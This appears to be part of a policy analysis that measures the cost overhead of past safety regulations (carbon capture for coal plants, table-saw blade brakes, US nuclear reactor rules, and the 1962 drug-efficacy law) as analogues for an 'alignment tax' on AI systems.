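In Rubin and colleagues' model, a coal plant with carbon capture generates 719 megawatts but delivers only 500. The plant itself uses the other 219 megawatts, or 30%. That is an upper limit on the output lost to capture, because it includes power for the pumps and fans that any coal plant needs.

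The model's costs give a lower estimate. Capture raises the cost of electricity from $44.90 to $73.40 per megawatt-hour, an overhead of 63%. The capture and compression equipment accounts for $17.50 of the increase. The other $11 comes from having less electricity to sell, which raises the cost of the boiler, coal and pollution controls from $44.90 to $55.90 per megawatt-hour. Losing about 20% of the plant's output would cause an increase of that size. Large plants are usually cheaper per megawatt than small ones, so the real loss is probably somewhat greater.

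This example adds one system at a time to a plant that would otherwise deliver 500 megawatts. We assume that the scrubber's pumps and fans use 2% of the output, and we use the lower estimate of 20% for carbon capture.

| | Scrubber | Carbon capture |
|---|---|---|
| Output penalty | 2% | 20% |
| Net output | 490 MW | 400 MW |
| Overhead from lost output | 2% | 25% |
| Overhead from equipment and running costs | about 12% | about 39% |
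| Total overhead per unit of electricity | about 14% | about 63% |

If the scrubber used 4%, its total overhead would rise only to about 16%. If capture used 30%, the plant would deliver 350 megawatts, and the lost output alone would add 43% to the cost of each unit of electricity. The 63% is relative to a plant that already has a scrubber, and it doesn't include transporting or storing the carbon dioxide.

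These estimates are for a plant that works as designed. When Rubin and colleagues published the model in 2007, nobody had run carbon capture at the scale of a modern power plant. The same limitation applies to the US National Energy Technology Laboratory's (NETL's) *Cost and Performance Baseline for Fossil Energy Plants Volume 1* (2025), which covers coal plants with and without capture. NETL warns that it estimates costs as if the technology were mature, so the first plants may be more expensive. For its coal plants, NETL kept the designs from its 2022 edition and updated the prices, which raised their capital cost per kilowatt by 23% (Bhattacharya, *Cost and Performance Baseline for Fossil Energy Plants*, 2025). The increase applied to the coal designs generally, so it doesn't much raise the percentage that capture adds to a plant's cost, but it does make each plant harder to finance.

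Capture might become cheaper, as scrubbers did. Rubin and colleagues expected the cost of electricity from a coal plant with capture to fall by 3.5% with each doubling of worldwide capacity beyond 5,000 megawatts. By 100,000 megawatts, which scrubbers took about 25 years to reach, the cost would be about 14% lower, or $63 per megawatt-hour. That is still 40% more than the cost of electricity from the model's plant without capture. The boiler and turbine are old technology with little left to improve, so most of the saving has to come from the capture system.

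### The 2024 rule and "adequately demonstrated"

EPA's 2024 rule, the Carbon Pollution Standards, was its third attempt in a decade to limit carbon dioxide from existing power plants. The first, in 2015, relied on moving electricity production from coal to cleaner sources. The second, in 2019, was much weaker and required only modest gains in efficiency. In 2022, the Supreme Court rejected the 2015 approach in *West Virginia v. EPA* because Congress had not given EPA the authority for it. The 2024 rule instead relied on measures that each plant could take itself.

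EPA based its limits for existing coal plants that would keep running long term on 90% carbon capture by January 2032. For coal plants that would close sooner, it based the limits on burning 40% natural gas by January 2030. New gas plants that run around the clock also had to meet a limit based on 90% capture from 2032. At the time, EPA projected $120 billion in health benefits through 2047, according to KSL's *Trump administration removes climate pollution limits on power plants*.

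Since the 1970s, the law had required the technology behind a limit to be "adequately demonstrated". In 2024, EPA found that 90% carbon capture met this test, but in 2026, under President Trump, it reversed that finding. It also found that capture was unreasonably expensive and that plants could not meet the limit by 2032, according to National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026).

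Supporters of the rule can cite scrubbers as a precedent. When EPA relied on scrubbers in 1971, the country had three commercial units and the technology had serious faults. Within two decades, scrubbers were reliable and cost half as much. Rubin and colleagues noted in 2004 that the chemical systems for capturing carbon dioxide resemble scrubbers in many respects.

But in the 1970s, companies could burn low-sulphur coal while engineers fixed the scrubber, and the standard allowed this for its first eight years. No low-carbon coal exists, so the owner of a long-term coal plant would have depended on capture working at full scale by a fixed date. Carbon capture also has several times the overhead of scrubbers. The history of scrubbers is a good reason to think a mandate would improve carbon capture, but it gives little reason to expect every plant to have it working by 2032.

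EPA proposed the repeal in June 2025 and announced the final version on 14 September 2026. The repeal removes all the limits based on 90% capture, along with the rest of the 2024 requirements for existing coal plants. It takes effect on 16 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026). Some requirements remain, including efficiency standards for new gas plants and a 2015 standard for new coal plants based on capturing part of their carbon dioxide. EPA has proposed to repeal these too, and is taking comments until 2 November. The Sierra Club and other environmental groups have promised to challenge the changes in court, so courts could still restore the 2024 rule.

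### Cost, law and politics

EPA claims that the repeal will save up to $310 billion. According to the fact sheet that EPA (2026) published with the repeal, these savings include lower electricity bills and tax credits that the government would no longer pay for storing carbon dioxide, so the figure is not an estimate of what power companies would have paid for capture. The credits would have moved part of that cost from power companies to taxpayers.

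The high cost of capture gave EPA a legal argument for the repeal, but it probably wasn't the main reason. EPA also wants to repeal the remaining limits, though the same fact sheet estimates that this would save only $370 million over 20 years, about a thousandth as much. In February 2026, EPA had already withdrawn its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and with it all greenhouse gas limits on cars and trucks. President Trump has called climate change a "con job", as The Korea Times' *EPA eliminates rule that limits planet-warming greenhouse gas emissions from power plants* (2026) reports. An administration with these views would most likely have repealed the rule even if complying with it had cost little.

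Cost made the repeal easier to defend. EPA based it largely on technical and economic evidence, so judges may be able to rule on it without deciding whether EPA can regulate carbon dioxide from power plants, as National Law Review notes. The Supreme Court's decision against the 2015 plan was about the limits of EPA's authority and had little to do with cost. Scrubbers were cheaper than carbon capture, and they also had a political advantage because the 1977 requirement helped miners of high-sulphur coal.

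Even if the 2024 rule had survived, many owners might have closed their plants instead of paying for capture. EPA says the rule would have forced many plants to retire early, and it expects its actions to increase coal production for power plants more than tenfold, presumably compared with production under the rule. EPA had an interest in making the rule look destructive, but its claim about early retirements is plausible given an overhead of 63%. In that case, few owners would have paid for capture, and most of the cost would have come from replacing coal plants with other sources of electricity.

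## Table-saw brakes: a proposed rule costing a large share of the product's price

Regulators dropped another costly rule, on table saws, before anyone had to comply. A table saw has a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. In 2017 and again in 2023, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed requiring every new table saw to limit the injury when a finger touches the blade. The required device would have more than doubled the price of the cheapest saws. CPSC withdrew the proposal in 2025.

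### How the device works

CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017) describes two versions of the technology. SawStop introduced the first in 2004. Its saws put a small electrical signal on the blade. The human body conducts electricity, so the signal changes when a finger touches the blade. A circuit detects the change and releases a spring, which forces an aluminium block into the spinning teeth. The blade's momentum then carries it below the table. This typically takes less than five thousandths of a second. Afterwards the owner has to buy a new brake cartridge for $95, and often a new blade for $30 to $90.

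Bosch's version, released in 2016, detects the finger in the same way, but instead of braking the blade, it uses a small explosive charge to drive a piston that knocks the blade below the table. This doesn't damage the blade. Neither version works on metal or very wet wood, which also conduct electricity, so users have to switch the device off to cut them.

Under CPSC's proposed rule, a saw of any design would pass if it cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe moving towards the blade at one metre per second. A deeper cut in a finger is likely to need more than simple treatment. In CPSC's tests, SawStop's saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres into the probe, and Bosch's cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres.

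### Why cheap saws would be hit hardest

Table saws come in three main classes. Bench saws are light and portable, and make up 79% of sales. Contractor saws are heavier and more accurate. Cabinet saws are heavier still and last more than 20 years on average.

The extra parts cost about the same on any type of table saw, at $58 to $74 according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). That is 40–50% of the price of the cheapest bench saw ($139), but only 4–5% of the price of the cheapest cabinet saw ($1,399). A light saw may also need a stronger frame to withstand the shock of the blade stopping. SawStop spent about $700,000 on tooling for its first bench saw, compared with $200,000 for its first larger saw.

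CPSC expected prices to rise by much more than the cost of the parts once redesign and other costs were included. It did not give an average price for each class, so the table shows the overhead on the cheapest model and on a saw in the middle of the price range.

| | Bench | Contractor | Cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | $139–1,399 | $599–1,999 | $1,399–4,999 |
| Price increase | $285–700 | $450–1,000 | $450–1,000 |
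| Overhead on the cheapest model | 205–504% | 75–167% | 32–71% |
| Overhead on a mid-range model | 37–91% | 35–77% | 14–31% |
| Fall in sales | 19–57% | 12–30% | 7–16% |

Even a mid-range cabinet saw would exceed the 10% that counts as substantial for an alignment tax. The cheapest bench saws would easily pass the second threshold, 100%, since CPSC expected them to cost $400 or more, almost three times as much as before. The 504% increase is unrealistic because hardly anyone would pay $839 for a saw that used to cost $139, and manufacturers would stop making it. CPSC expected sales to fall by 17–50% across all three classes.

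The ranges are wide partly because CPSC relied on sources with opposite interests. Its low estimate of the manufacturing cost for bench saws, $193, comes from SawStop, which stood to gain from the rule. The high estimate, $651, comes from the Power Tool Institute (PTI), a trade group of manufacturers that opposed it. CPSC describes this as the inflation-adjusted midpoint of PTI's range of $100 to $800, but that midpoint is $450, or about $564 at the rate CPSC used to adjust the $800. The lower half of the range is therefore more plausible, at least once manufacturers have some experience. CPSC expected the added cost to fall after about five years.

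### How the rule passed a cost-benefit test

CPSC estimated that table-saw blades caused 49,176 injuries needing medical treatment in 2017, about 9% of them amputations. It valued the total harm at $3.97 billion a year, or about $80,000 per injury. Amputations accounted for more than half of the total.

The calculation for a bench saw shows why such an expensive device could be worth buying. Each year there are about 559 injuries for every 100,000 bench saws in use, or roughly one injury for every 18 saws over a saw's ten-year life. The average injury costs about $73,000, so the expected cost is a little over $400 per saw per year. CPSC discounted later years at 3% to get a total of $3,503 over the saw's life. It assumed that the device would prevent 90% of the harm, a benefit of $3,153.

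The costs include the manufacturing cost, replacement brakes and blades, and the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw.

| Over the life of one saw | Bench | Contractor | Cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury costs avoided | $3,153 | $5,175 | $11,579 |
| Cost of the rule | $338–1,210 | $531–1,376 | $576–1,276 |

The benefit is at least two and a half times the cost in every class. The test compares the cost of the device with the harm it prevents, so a $300 device that prevents $3,000 of injuries passes whether the saw costs $139 or $5,000. The saw's price matters only through lost sales, because a larger percentage increase drives away more buyers. CPSC included that loss, and even its high estimate was only $462 per bench saw sold.

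CPSC put the total net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. This is somewhat too high, because its final calculation did not subtract the 10% of harm that it had assumed the device would not prevent. Subtracting it gives about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion. In its 2017 proposal, CPSC had estimated $625 million to $2.3 billion.

Most of the benefit is avoided pain and suffering, which CPSC valued using jury awards in product liability cases. Medical costs and lost work make up only 31% of the harm. If we count only those, and assume the same share for every class of saw, the benefit for a bench saw falls to about $980, which is above the low estimate of cost but below the high one. Pain should count for something, but the case for putting the device on cheap saws depends a good deal on how much.

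PTI objected that the 2017 proposal underestimated the cost of replacement parts, which CPSC had put at $11 a year and PTI put at $36. In 2023, CPSC raised its estimate to $14 and conceded that the costs would exceed the benefits if PTI was right. That concession doesn't fit CPSC's own figures, because an extra $22 a year adds less than $200 over the life of a bench saw, far less than the net benefit of more than $1,900.

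### Objections and replies

Most comments on the 2017 proposal opposed it, and only about 66 of 437 supported a mandatory standard. Many hobbyists and small woodworking businesses said they would no longer be able to afford a saw. Some critics already owned a SawStop but thought other people should be free to buy a cheaper saw and take the risk. CPSC replied that careful users also get hurt, for example when the blade catches the wood and throws it, pulling a hand into the blade. This answers the claim that only careless people need the device, but not the objection that informed buyers should be free to decline it.

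Critics also warned that people who couldn't afford a new saw would keep an old one or cut wood in more dangerous ways. CPSC accepted that some would, but calculated that the rule would still be worthwhile if it prevented only 70% of the harm. For a bench saw, the benefit would then be about $2,450 and the cost at most $1,210.

Seven of the 23 firms supplying the US market were small, and they would have had fewer sales over which to spread the cost of redesigning their saws. The SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses, predicted in its *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) that most or all small manufacturers would leave the market. The office had earlier suggested letting a company sell saws without the device if it also sold one with it. CPSC considered similar options but thought they would leave too many injuries unaddressed. It agreed that some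 small firms would probably leave, though the ones it had information from made no more than 8% of their revenue from table saws.

The patents were probably the most serious problem. SawStop's founders had asked CPSC for a mandatory standard in 2003, and the company had filed more than 100 patents on its safety systems. In January 2017, the US International Trade Commission banned imports of Bosch's saw because it infringed two of them. In its proposal four months later, CPSC admitted that SawStop might effectively have a monopoly on the technology until its patents expired.

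By 2023, two patents had expired and another company, Felder, had invented a system that uses electromagnets to pull the blade away before a finger touches it. CPSC proposed to give manufacturers three years to develop or license a device. But Felder offered its system only on a saw that cost more than $25,000, and Bosch's was still off the American market. In practice, a company that made $200 saws would have had to negotiate with SawStop, and CPSC could not estimate what SawStop would charge. CPSC left royalties out of its cost-benefit analysis because they transfer money between companies without using up resources, but buyers would still have had to pay them.

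PTI argued that the rule was unnecessary because a voluntary standard had required better blade guards since 2010. CPSC's own study of injuries in 2017 partly supported this, finding that saws with the older guards were about seven times as likely to injure someone as saws with the new ones. CPSC conceded that if the new guards work that well, the net benefits of the rule "would not be strongly negative and could be positive", which is a much weaker claim than net benefits of a billion dollars a year. But the number of injuries did not fall between 2010 and 2021, even as saws with the new guards became the majority. The guard was also off in about 89% of the injuries in 2017, often because some cuts can't be made with it on. The new guards may help a little, but if they made saws seven times safer, hospital records would have shown a fall in injuries.

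### The withdrawal

Supporters kept pressing for the rule after the 2023 proposal. Consumer Reports' *CR comments to CPSC on table saws SNPR* (2024) asked CPSC to finish it as soon as possible, noting that about 87 people a day went to emergency departments with table-saw injuries. According to the National Consumers League (2023), CPSC had never proposed a rule that it expected to prevent more injuries or save more money.

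CPSC instead abandoned the rule on 20 August 2025, under new leadership. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) objects in general terms to rules that impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice, reduce competition or give foreign competitors an unfair advantage. The last objection may refer to SawStop, which a German group owned by then. The statement contains no new estimate of the rule's costs or benefits. The withdrawal became official on 29 September, according to the Federal Register (2025), and CPSC would have to start again with a new proposal to revive the rule. Consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty", according to ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles*.

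The withdrawal of the table-saw proposal is poor evidence that governments won't impose an overhead of 100% or more. CPSC dropped proposed rules on off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters the same day, so its new leadership might well have withdrawn a cheap table-saw rule too. The patents would also have been a problem at almost any price. And a majority of commissioners had twice been willing to consider an overhead of that size. They voted 3–2 in 2017 and 3–1 in 2023 to publish the proposals, knowing that the cheapest saws would more than double in price, though neither vote led to a final rule.

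The case shows that a large estimated net benefit isn't enough to get an expensive rule adopted. The device's cost let opponents argue about affordability, small firms and the freedom to buy a cheap saw. The argument about freedom is unusually strong for table saws because the person who chooses the saw is often the one injured. It would be weaker against a rule for AI systems whose failures could hurt people who never chose to use them.

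## Nuclear reactors and the cost of safety rules

American power companies built dozens of nuclear reactors while the safety rules for them kept growing. In *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject* (1985), Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst who then opposed nuclear power, calculated that a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor cost $150–200 million in the early 1970s and $3 billion by 1985. Adjusted for inflation, that is about a sixfold increase. Researchers still disagree about how much of the increase the safety rules caused.

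Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so a plant needs backup cooling systems. It also has a containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete that holds in radioactive material if the cooling fails. The Atomic Energy Commission set the rules for these systems until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. The NRC tightened its rules sharply after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979.

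### How costs and building times changed

In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the largest collection of reactor costs. It covers 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all reactors built, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Lovering and Nordhaus worked for the institute, which supports nuclear power. The collection uses the *overnight cost*, which is what a plant would cost if its owner could build it instantly and so paid no interest.

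Using their data, Roger Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American overnight costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after Three Mile Island, in 2010 dollars. The higher figure must be near the top of the range, because one of the last reactors, St. Lucie-2 in Florida, cost $3,100 per kilowatt. Plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build. By the late 1970s, 150 to 200 months was normal, and several plants took more than 20 years.

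Reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. But costs had started rising much earlier. They rose 15–20% between March 1967 and March 1968 alone, according to a government report cited in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*. Labour and materials accounted for about 6%, and changing interpretations of safety requirements for part of the rest.

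Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected to using overnight cost, which excludes interest, for plants that take a decade to build. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, report that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. A plant with an overnight cost of $100 would therefore have cost $154 in total at the earlier share and $286 at the later one. Longer construction and higher interest rates would have raised the total by 86% even if the overnight cost had stayed the same.

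### How a new rule raised the cost

Most of the trouble came from rules that changed during construction. Komanoff, cited by Pielke, counted 21 official guides on acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978, and regulators often applied them to unfinished plants. A 1971 court decision forced the Atomic Energy Commission to revise its rules, which affected 88 reactors in planning, construction or licensing. Accidents led to other changes. The Cato Institute gives the example of a 1975 fire that burned a room full of cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

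Suppose a builder has run the cables for a reactor's main and backup controls through one room, and the regulator then decides that a single fire must not be able to destroy both. Including the extra cable and a fireproof wall in the original plans would have cost little. Now engineers have to find a new route that avoids the pipes other crews have installed, and redo the safety calculations. Workers tear out what they built and start again, and crews who need the room wait until inspectors have checked the new work.

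The US Department of Energy kept a database of the cost of a standard reactor, and its last edition, from 1988, describes much the same sequence. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues' summary of it, safety rules multiplied, owners and designers reacted to each one, and construction often started before enough of the engineering was done. Managers became preoccupied with inspections, and workers' morale fell.

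Construction rules and paperwork grew too. Builders followed fairly informal practices in the 1960s, but during the 1970s regulators began to specify how to pour concrete and test reinforcing steel. After Three Mile Island, companies had to document much more of their work, and the NRC put its own inspectors on site. A reader of Pielke's article, who says he managed the NRC's work on the Shoreham plant in New York, recalls that the plant's owner had to put up a new building for three emergency generators at the end of licensing because the original supplier had ignored the quality rules.

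All this left many workers idle. A survey of six plants found that skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for another crew or working in overcrowded areas. But missing tools and materials, which had little to do with safety rules, caused 27% of the lost time. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that workers installed per hour fell by 40%. The amount of concrete fell by 50%, which doubles the labour cost of each cubic metre at a given wage.

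Meanwhile, the owner was paying interest on a plant that produced nothing. Komanoff thinks people overstate this expense. He argues that with interest at 10%, customers are no worse off paying $3.3 billion for a reactor next year than $3 billion today, since they keep their money for another year. He is right about the money, but customers also have to get a year's electricity from somewhere else. Delay matters even more in medicine.

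### How much of the increase did safety rules cause?

Komanoff compared the costs of completed nuclear and coal plants, which helps control for higher wages and interest rates because they raised the cost of both. In 1971, a nuclear plant cost 1.05 times as much to build as a coal plant of the same capacity. By 1978 the ratio was 1.5, even though the newer coal plants had scrubbers, and for plants built in the 1980s it was between 2.0 and 2.5. Nuclear plants had therefore become 90–140% more expensive relative to coal plants since 1971.

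He blamed this mainly on new and more strictly applied safety requirements that enlarged projects during construction, and on managers who couldn't cope with the changes. He did not say how much each contributed. The 90–140% figure includes the cost of bad management, so it may overstate the cost of the rules. But coal plants were also paying for new pollution controls, which makes the nuclear increase look smaller than it was.

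In *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (1990), Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, claimed that regulation had raised the plants' cost several times over. He relied on estimates by United Engineers, the Department of Energy's contractor, which repeatedly priced the same kind of plant under the rules then in force. Successive estimates can show that a plant needs more labour and steel than before, but not whether a rule, a designer or a bad manager is responsible. Komanoff also found that United Engineers' forecasts were consistently far below reactors' actual costs.

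Eash-Gates and colleagues used the same series of estimates but were much more cautious about why costs rose. They split the cost of one standard design into 61 parts and found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. A badly run project also needs more engineers and supervisors, so the 72% is not the share due to regulation, although people sometimes cite it that way.

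To get closer to the causes, they modelled the cost of the containment building from the volume of steel and concrete, the price of each, wages, and the amount workers installed per hour. They calculated how much each factor had added to the cost, then used patents, journal papers and surveys of workers to attribute the changes to broader causes. The building's direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety staff and inspectors interfering with construction caused about 30% of the increase. Research and development caused another 30%, and most of the rest came from slowdowns that no rule required.

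The 30% estimate is probably too low for safety as a whole. For example, the newer design has a steel shell five times as thick, partly so that air can cool the reactor in an emergency without pumps or operators. The study counts this safety feature as research and development because the designers also wanted a simpler plant. The estimate also covers a single building, which made up only 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, and most of the increase in that building's cost came after 1987. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about why whole plants became so expensive around the time of Three Mile Island.

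Even so, we can compare the rules with a substantial alignment tax without knowing exactly how much of the cost increase they caused. Reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones, an increase of 180%. The overhead from the new rules is 180% multiplied by the share of that increase they caused.

| Share of the increase caused by safety rules | Overhead |
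|---|---|
| 6% | about 10% |
| 30% | 54% |
| 56% | about 100% |
| 100% | 180% |

The rules would pass the 10% threshold even if they caused only 6% of the increase, and nobody in this dispute puts their share that low. To pass 100%, they would need to have caused more than half of it. Komanoff's comparison with coal makes that plausible, but no one has shown it.

These overheads leave out interest and the safety systems that earlier reactors already had, so the full cost of safety was higher. But Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues point out in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors* that Lovering's team did not adjust for changes in the price of labour and materials. Owners would also have paid for some of the safety work without a rule, because a meltdown can ruin a very expensive plant.

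### France and South Korea

Reactor costs rose much more slowly in France than in the United States, which suggests that strict safety rules don't always make reactors so expensive. The French state utility, EDF, built 34 reactors of one series, typically in 65 to 90 months each, and costs within the series rose only modestly. They rose more when EDF moved to larger and more complex designs. Komanoff (2026), in *Nuclear Power*, reports that costs across the whole French programme rose 3–4% a year in real terms. That adds 34–48% to the cost of a plant over a decade, whereas the 14% a year he had found in the United States nearly quadruples it.

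Koomey and colleagues say the French figures in the 2016 study are too low. The study's €73 billion total for the French reactors leaves out €10 billion of engineering and other costs and €23 billion of interest, which bring the total to €106 billion. But interest makes up only 22% of that, compared with an average of 46% for American reactors, so the corrected figures still suggest that France saved a lot by building quickly.

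South Korea's reactor costs fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for its first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, to $1,690 for those begun in 1997. The most recent ones in the data cost up to $2,061. A single state-owned company built one standard design repeatedly. The cost figures come from that company, and no independent auditor has checked them. Gilbert and colleagues noticed that the number of Korean reactors in the study varies between 24 and 28, and they suspect that the study includes estimates for unfinished plants. In 2012, a scandal over the certification of parts delayed several reactors, which raises some doubt about how closely Korean builders had been following the quality rules.

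Pielke credits much of the French and Korean success to standard designs. But Eash-Gates and colleagues found that in the United States, costs rose within each of the four most common reactor designs. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Standard designs save money only if builders can repeat them, but American plants with the same reactor often differed in other ways, and the rules changed between one plant and the next.

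None of these studies measured how strict each country's rules were, so the lower costs in France and South Korea don't prove that the same level of safety would have cost less in the United States. St. Lucie-2 is better evidence, because it had the same regulator as the reactors that cost three times as much. Its owner finished it in 1983, after a little over six years, though Komanoff mentions several slower projects of the time that cost even less. Good management could evidently avoid much of the increase but not all of it, since St. Lucie-2 still cost about three times as much as a reactor from the 1960s.

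### Cancelled orders and the long halt

American power companies stopped buying reactors. Cohen wrote that they would not complete any ordered since 1974, and that they had abandoned many dozens partway through construction. After Three Mile Island, nobody started building another reactor until 2009. Two projects then went ahead, and the owners of one, in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

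Cohen and Komanoff both say cost was the main reason for nuclear power's decline. Nuclear fuel is cheaper than coal, so a nuclear plant could cost 20–40% more to build than a coal plant and still produce electricity at the same price. By the 1980s, a nuclear plant cost at least twice as much to build. But the industry's troubles began before the Three Mile Island accident, when growth in electricity demand had become hard to predict. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of the cancellations came before the accident. They agree that the accident led to costlier rules, but they don't think it explains the whole decline.

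Whether the industry paid for the safety rules depends on which reactors we count. The owners of finished reactors did pay, and passed much of the cost on to customers. The owners of abandoned reactors spent a great deal of money but got no electricity, and the public got no safer power plant. Shoreham was finished, but it came close to the same result because, according to the former NRC manager, it never ran above 5% of full power. Reactors that were never ordered cost their would-be owners nothing, so they shouldn't count as examples of an industry paying a large safety cost. Many coal plant owners might likewise have chosen not to pay for carbon capture under the carbon-capture rule.

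The halt may still have harmed others. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) argues that some countries lose billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year by doing without nuclear power. The losses depend on what replaces the reactors, and are largest when coal does. Society bears these losses because of the rules, but they aren't evidence that a company would pay for safety and stay in business.

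The finished reactors show that a government can force companies to bear an overhead well above 10%, though the circumstances were unusual. Many owners had already spent heavily when the new rules arrived, so finishing the plant could look better than writing it off. Most of their customers couldn't switch to another supplier. Far fewer owners would probably have built a reactor if they had known the full cost at the start. An AI company could more easily decide not to train its next model, and its customers could more easily leave.

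### Loosening the rules

The US government is trying to get companies to build reactors again. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on licences within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations. The chief executive of Constellation, the largest operator of American nuclear plants, said at the signing that regulatory delay was the industry's biggest problem, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

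In March 2026, the NRC approved a new, voluntary route to a licence, which Congress had asked for in 2019. An applicant can propose its own measures of risk and show that its design meets them, instead of following detailed instructions written for older reactors. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell 2026) notes that the rule also drops a proposed requirement for a programme to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", though general radiation limits still apply.

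In October, the NRC let applicants reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors. It then set limits of 18, 12 or 6 months for hearings in which opponents challenge a licence, depending on how complex the case is. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that these limits apply to cases announced from 3 December 2026.

The NRC says neither of the October rules lowers its safety standards. Critics worry that the agency will miss things because it is making decisions faster with fewer experienced staff. One of its commissioners told Congress in May that the people the agency had lost were "the very senior, most experienced folks", as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports.

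Most of these reforms speed up licensing, but much of the cost increase in the 1970s and 1980s came from changes during construction. The NRC can still order such changes under its "backfit" rule. Pielke wants Congress to allow them only when the NRC finds a substantial hazard, which would address that source of cost more directly.

Even stable rules may not make reactors cheap. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the only American reactors both started and finished this century, cost about $35 billion. The Energy Department blamed the overruns on unfinished engineering, late deliveries, faulty components that had to be redone, and a workforce that had lost its experience during the 30-year halt. Komanoff, who now supports nuclear power, calls Vogtle's main owner a "serial incompetent manager" and forecasts that new reactors will cost about half as much per kilowatt as Vogtle. His forecast of $8,200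 per kilowatt excludes interest and is still more than one and a half times what St. Lucie-2 cost, after adjusting for inflation since 2010.

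## Drug trials after the 1962 US law

A company developing a new drug, like one building a reactor, spends money for years before it earns any. Since 1962, US law has required companies to prove that a drug works before selling it, which usually means testing it on hundreds or thousands of patients. A comparison with Britain suggests that the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug. The industry paid the extra cost, and its spending on research rose.

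### What the law added

A 1938 law already required companies to submit evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA did not object within a limited time, the company could start selling the drug.

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. Critics told him that companies patented minor variants of existing drugs and sold them at high prices with exaggerated claims. Doctors believed the claims too easily, partly because they weren't the ones paying. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) doubts that Congress would have acted without thalidomide, which caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use.

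The 1962 law, known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, requires a company to give the FDA scientific evidence that a drug has the effects the company claims. Before testing the drug on people, the company has to submit animal test results and a plan for the human trials, which the FDA can change or stop. The law also removed the FDA's deadline, so a company can't sell a drug until the agency actively approves it. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) reports a rough estimate that the average approval took 7 months before the law and 27 months by 1967.

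### The fall in new drugs

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new drugs a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. These figures count only chemical compounds never sold there before, and exclude new brands and combinations.

Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. He assumed that the number of drugs companies want on the market depends on how many prescriptions people fill and how much they spend on doctors. He also assumed that companies close part of the gap between that number and the number they already have each year. He fitted this model to the years 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict the years that followed. It predicted 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than companies introduced, so he attributed the whole fall in new drugs to the law.

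But the number of new drugs was already falling before the law, from a peak of 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. Peltzman treats this decline as one of two ordinary cycles since the war, and his model predicts a recovery. He may be right, but the prediction depends on only 15 years of data. His comparison with Britain also gives a smaller effect. Between 1960–61 and 1966–71, the number of new drugs in the United States fell by 54% relative to Britain, while his model implies that the law caused a fall of 66%. He argues that the comparison understates the effect, because British companies also sold drugs in America and would have dropped some that the new law made too expensive.

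It's also possible that many of the missing drugs were no loss. Peltzman counted the new drugs that the American Medical Association's evaluations suggested might be ineffective, or no better than an alternative. He found 16 among 80 drugs from 1960–62 and 9 among 94 from 1964–70, a fall from 20% to 10%. He didn't consider this strong evidence of improvement, since a difference of that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Even if the improvement was real, the law stopped more useful drugs than doubtful ones. If it prevented 25 drugs a year, and the same percentages apply to all new drugs, about seven of the 25 would have been doubtful and eighteen useful.

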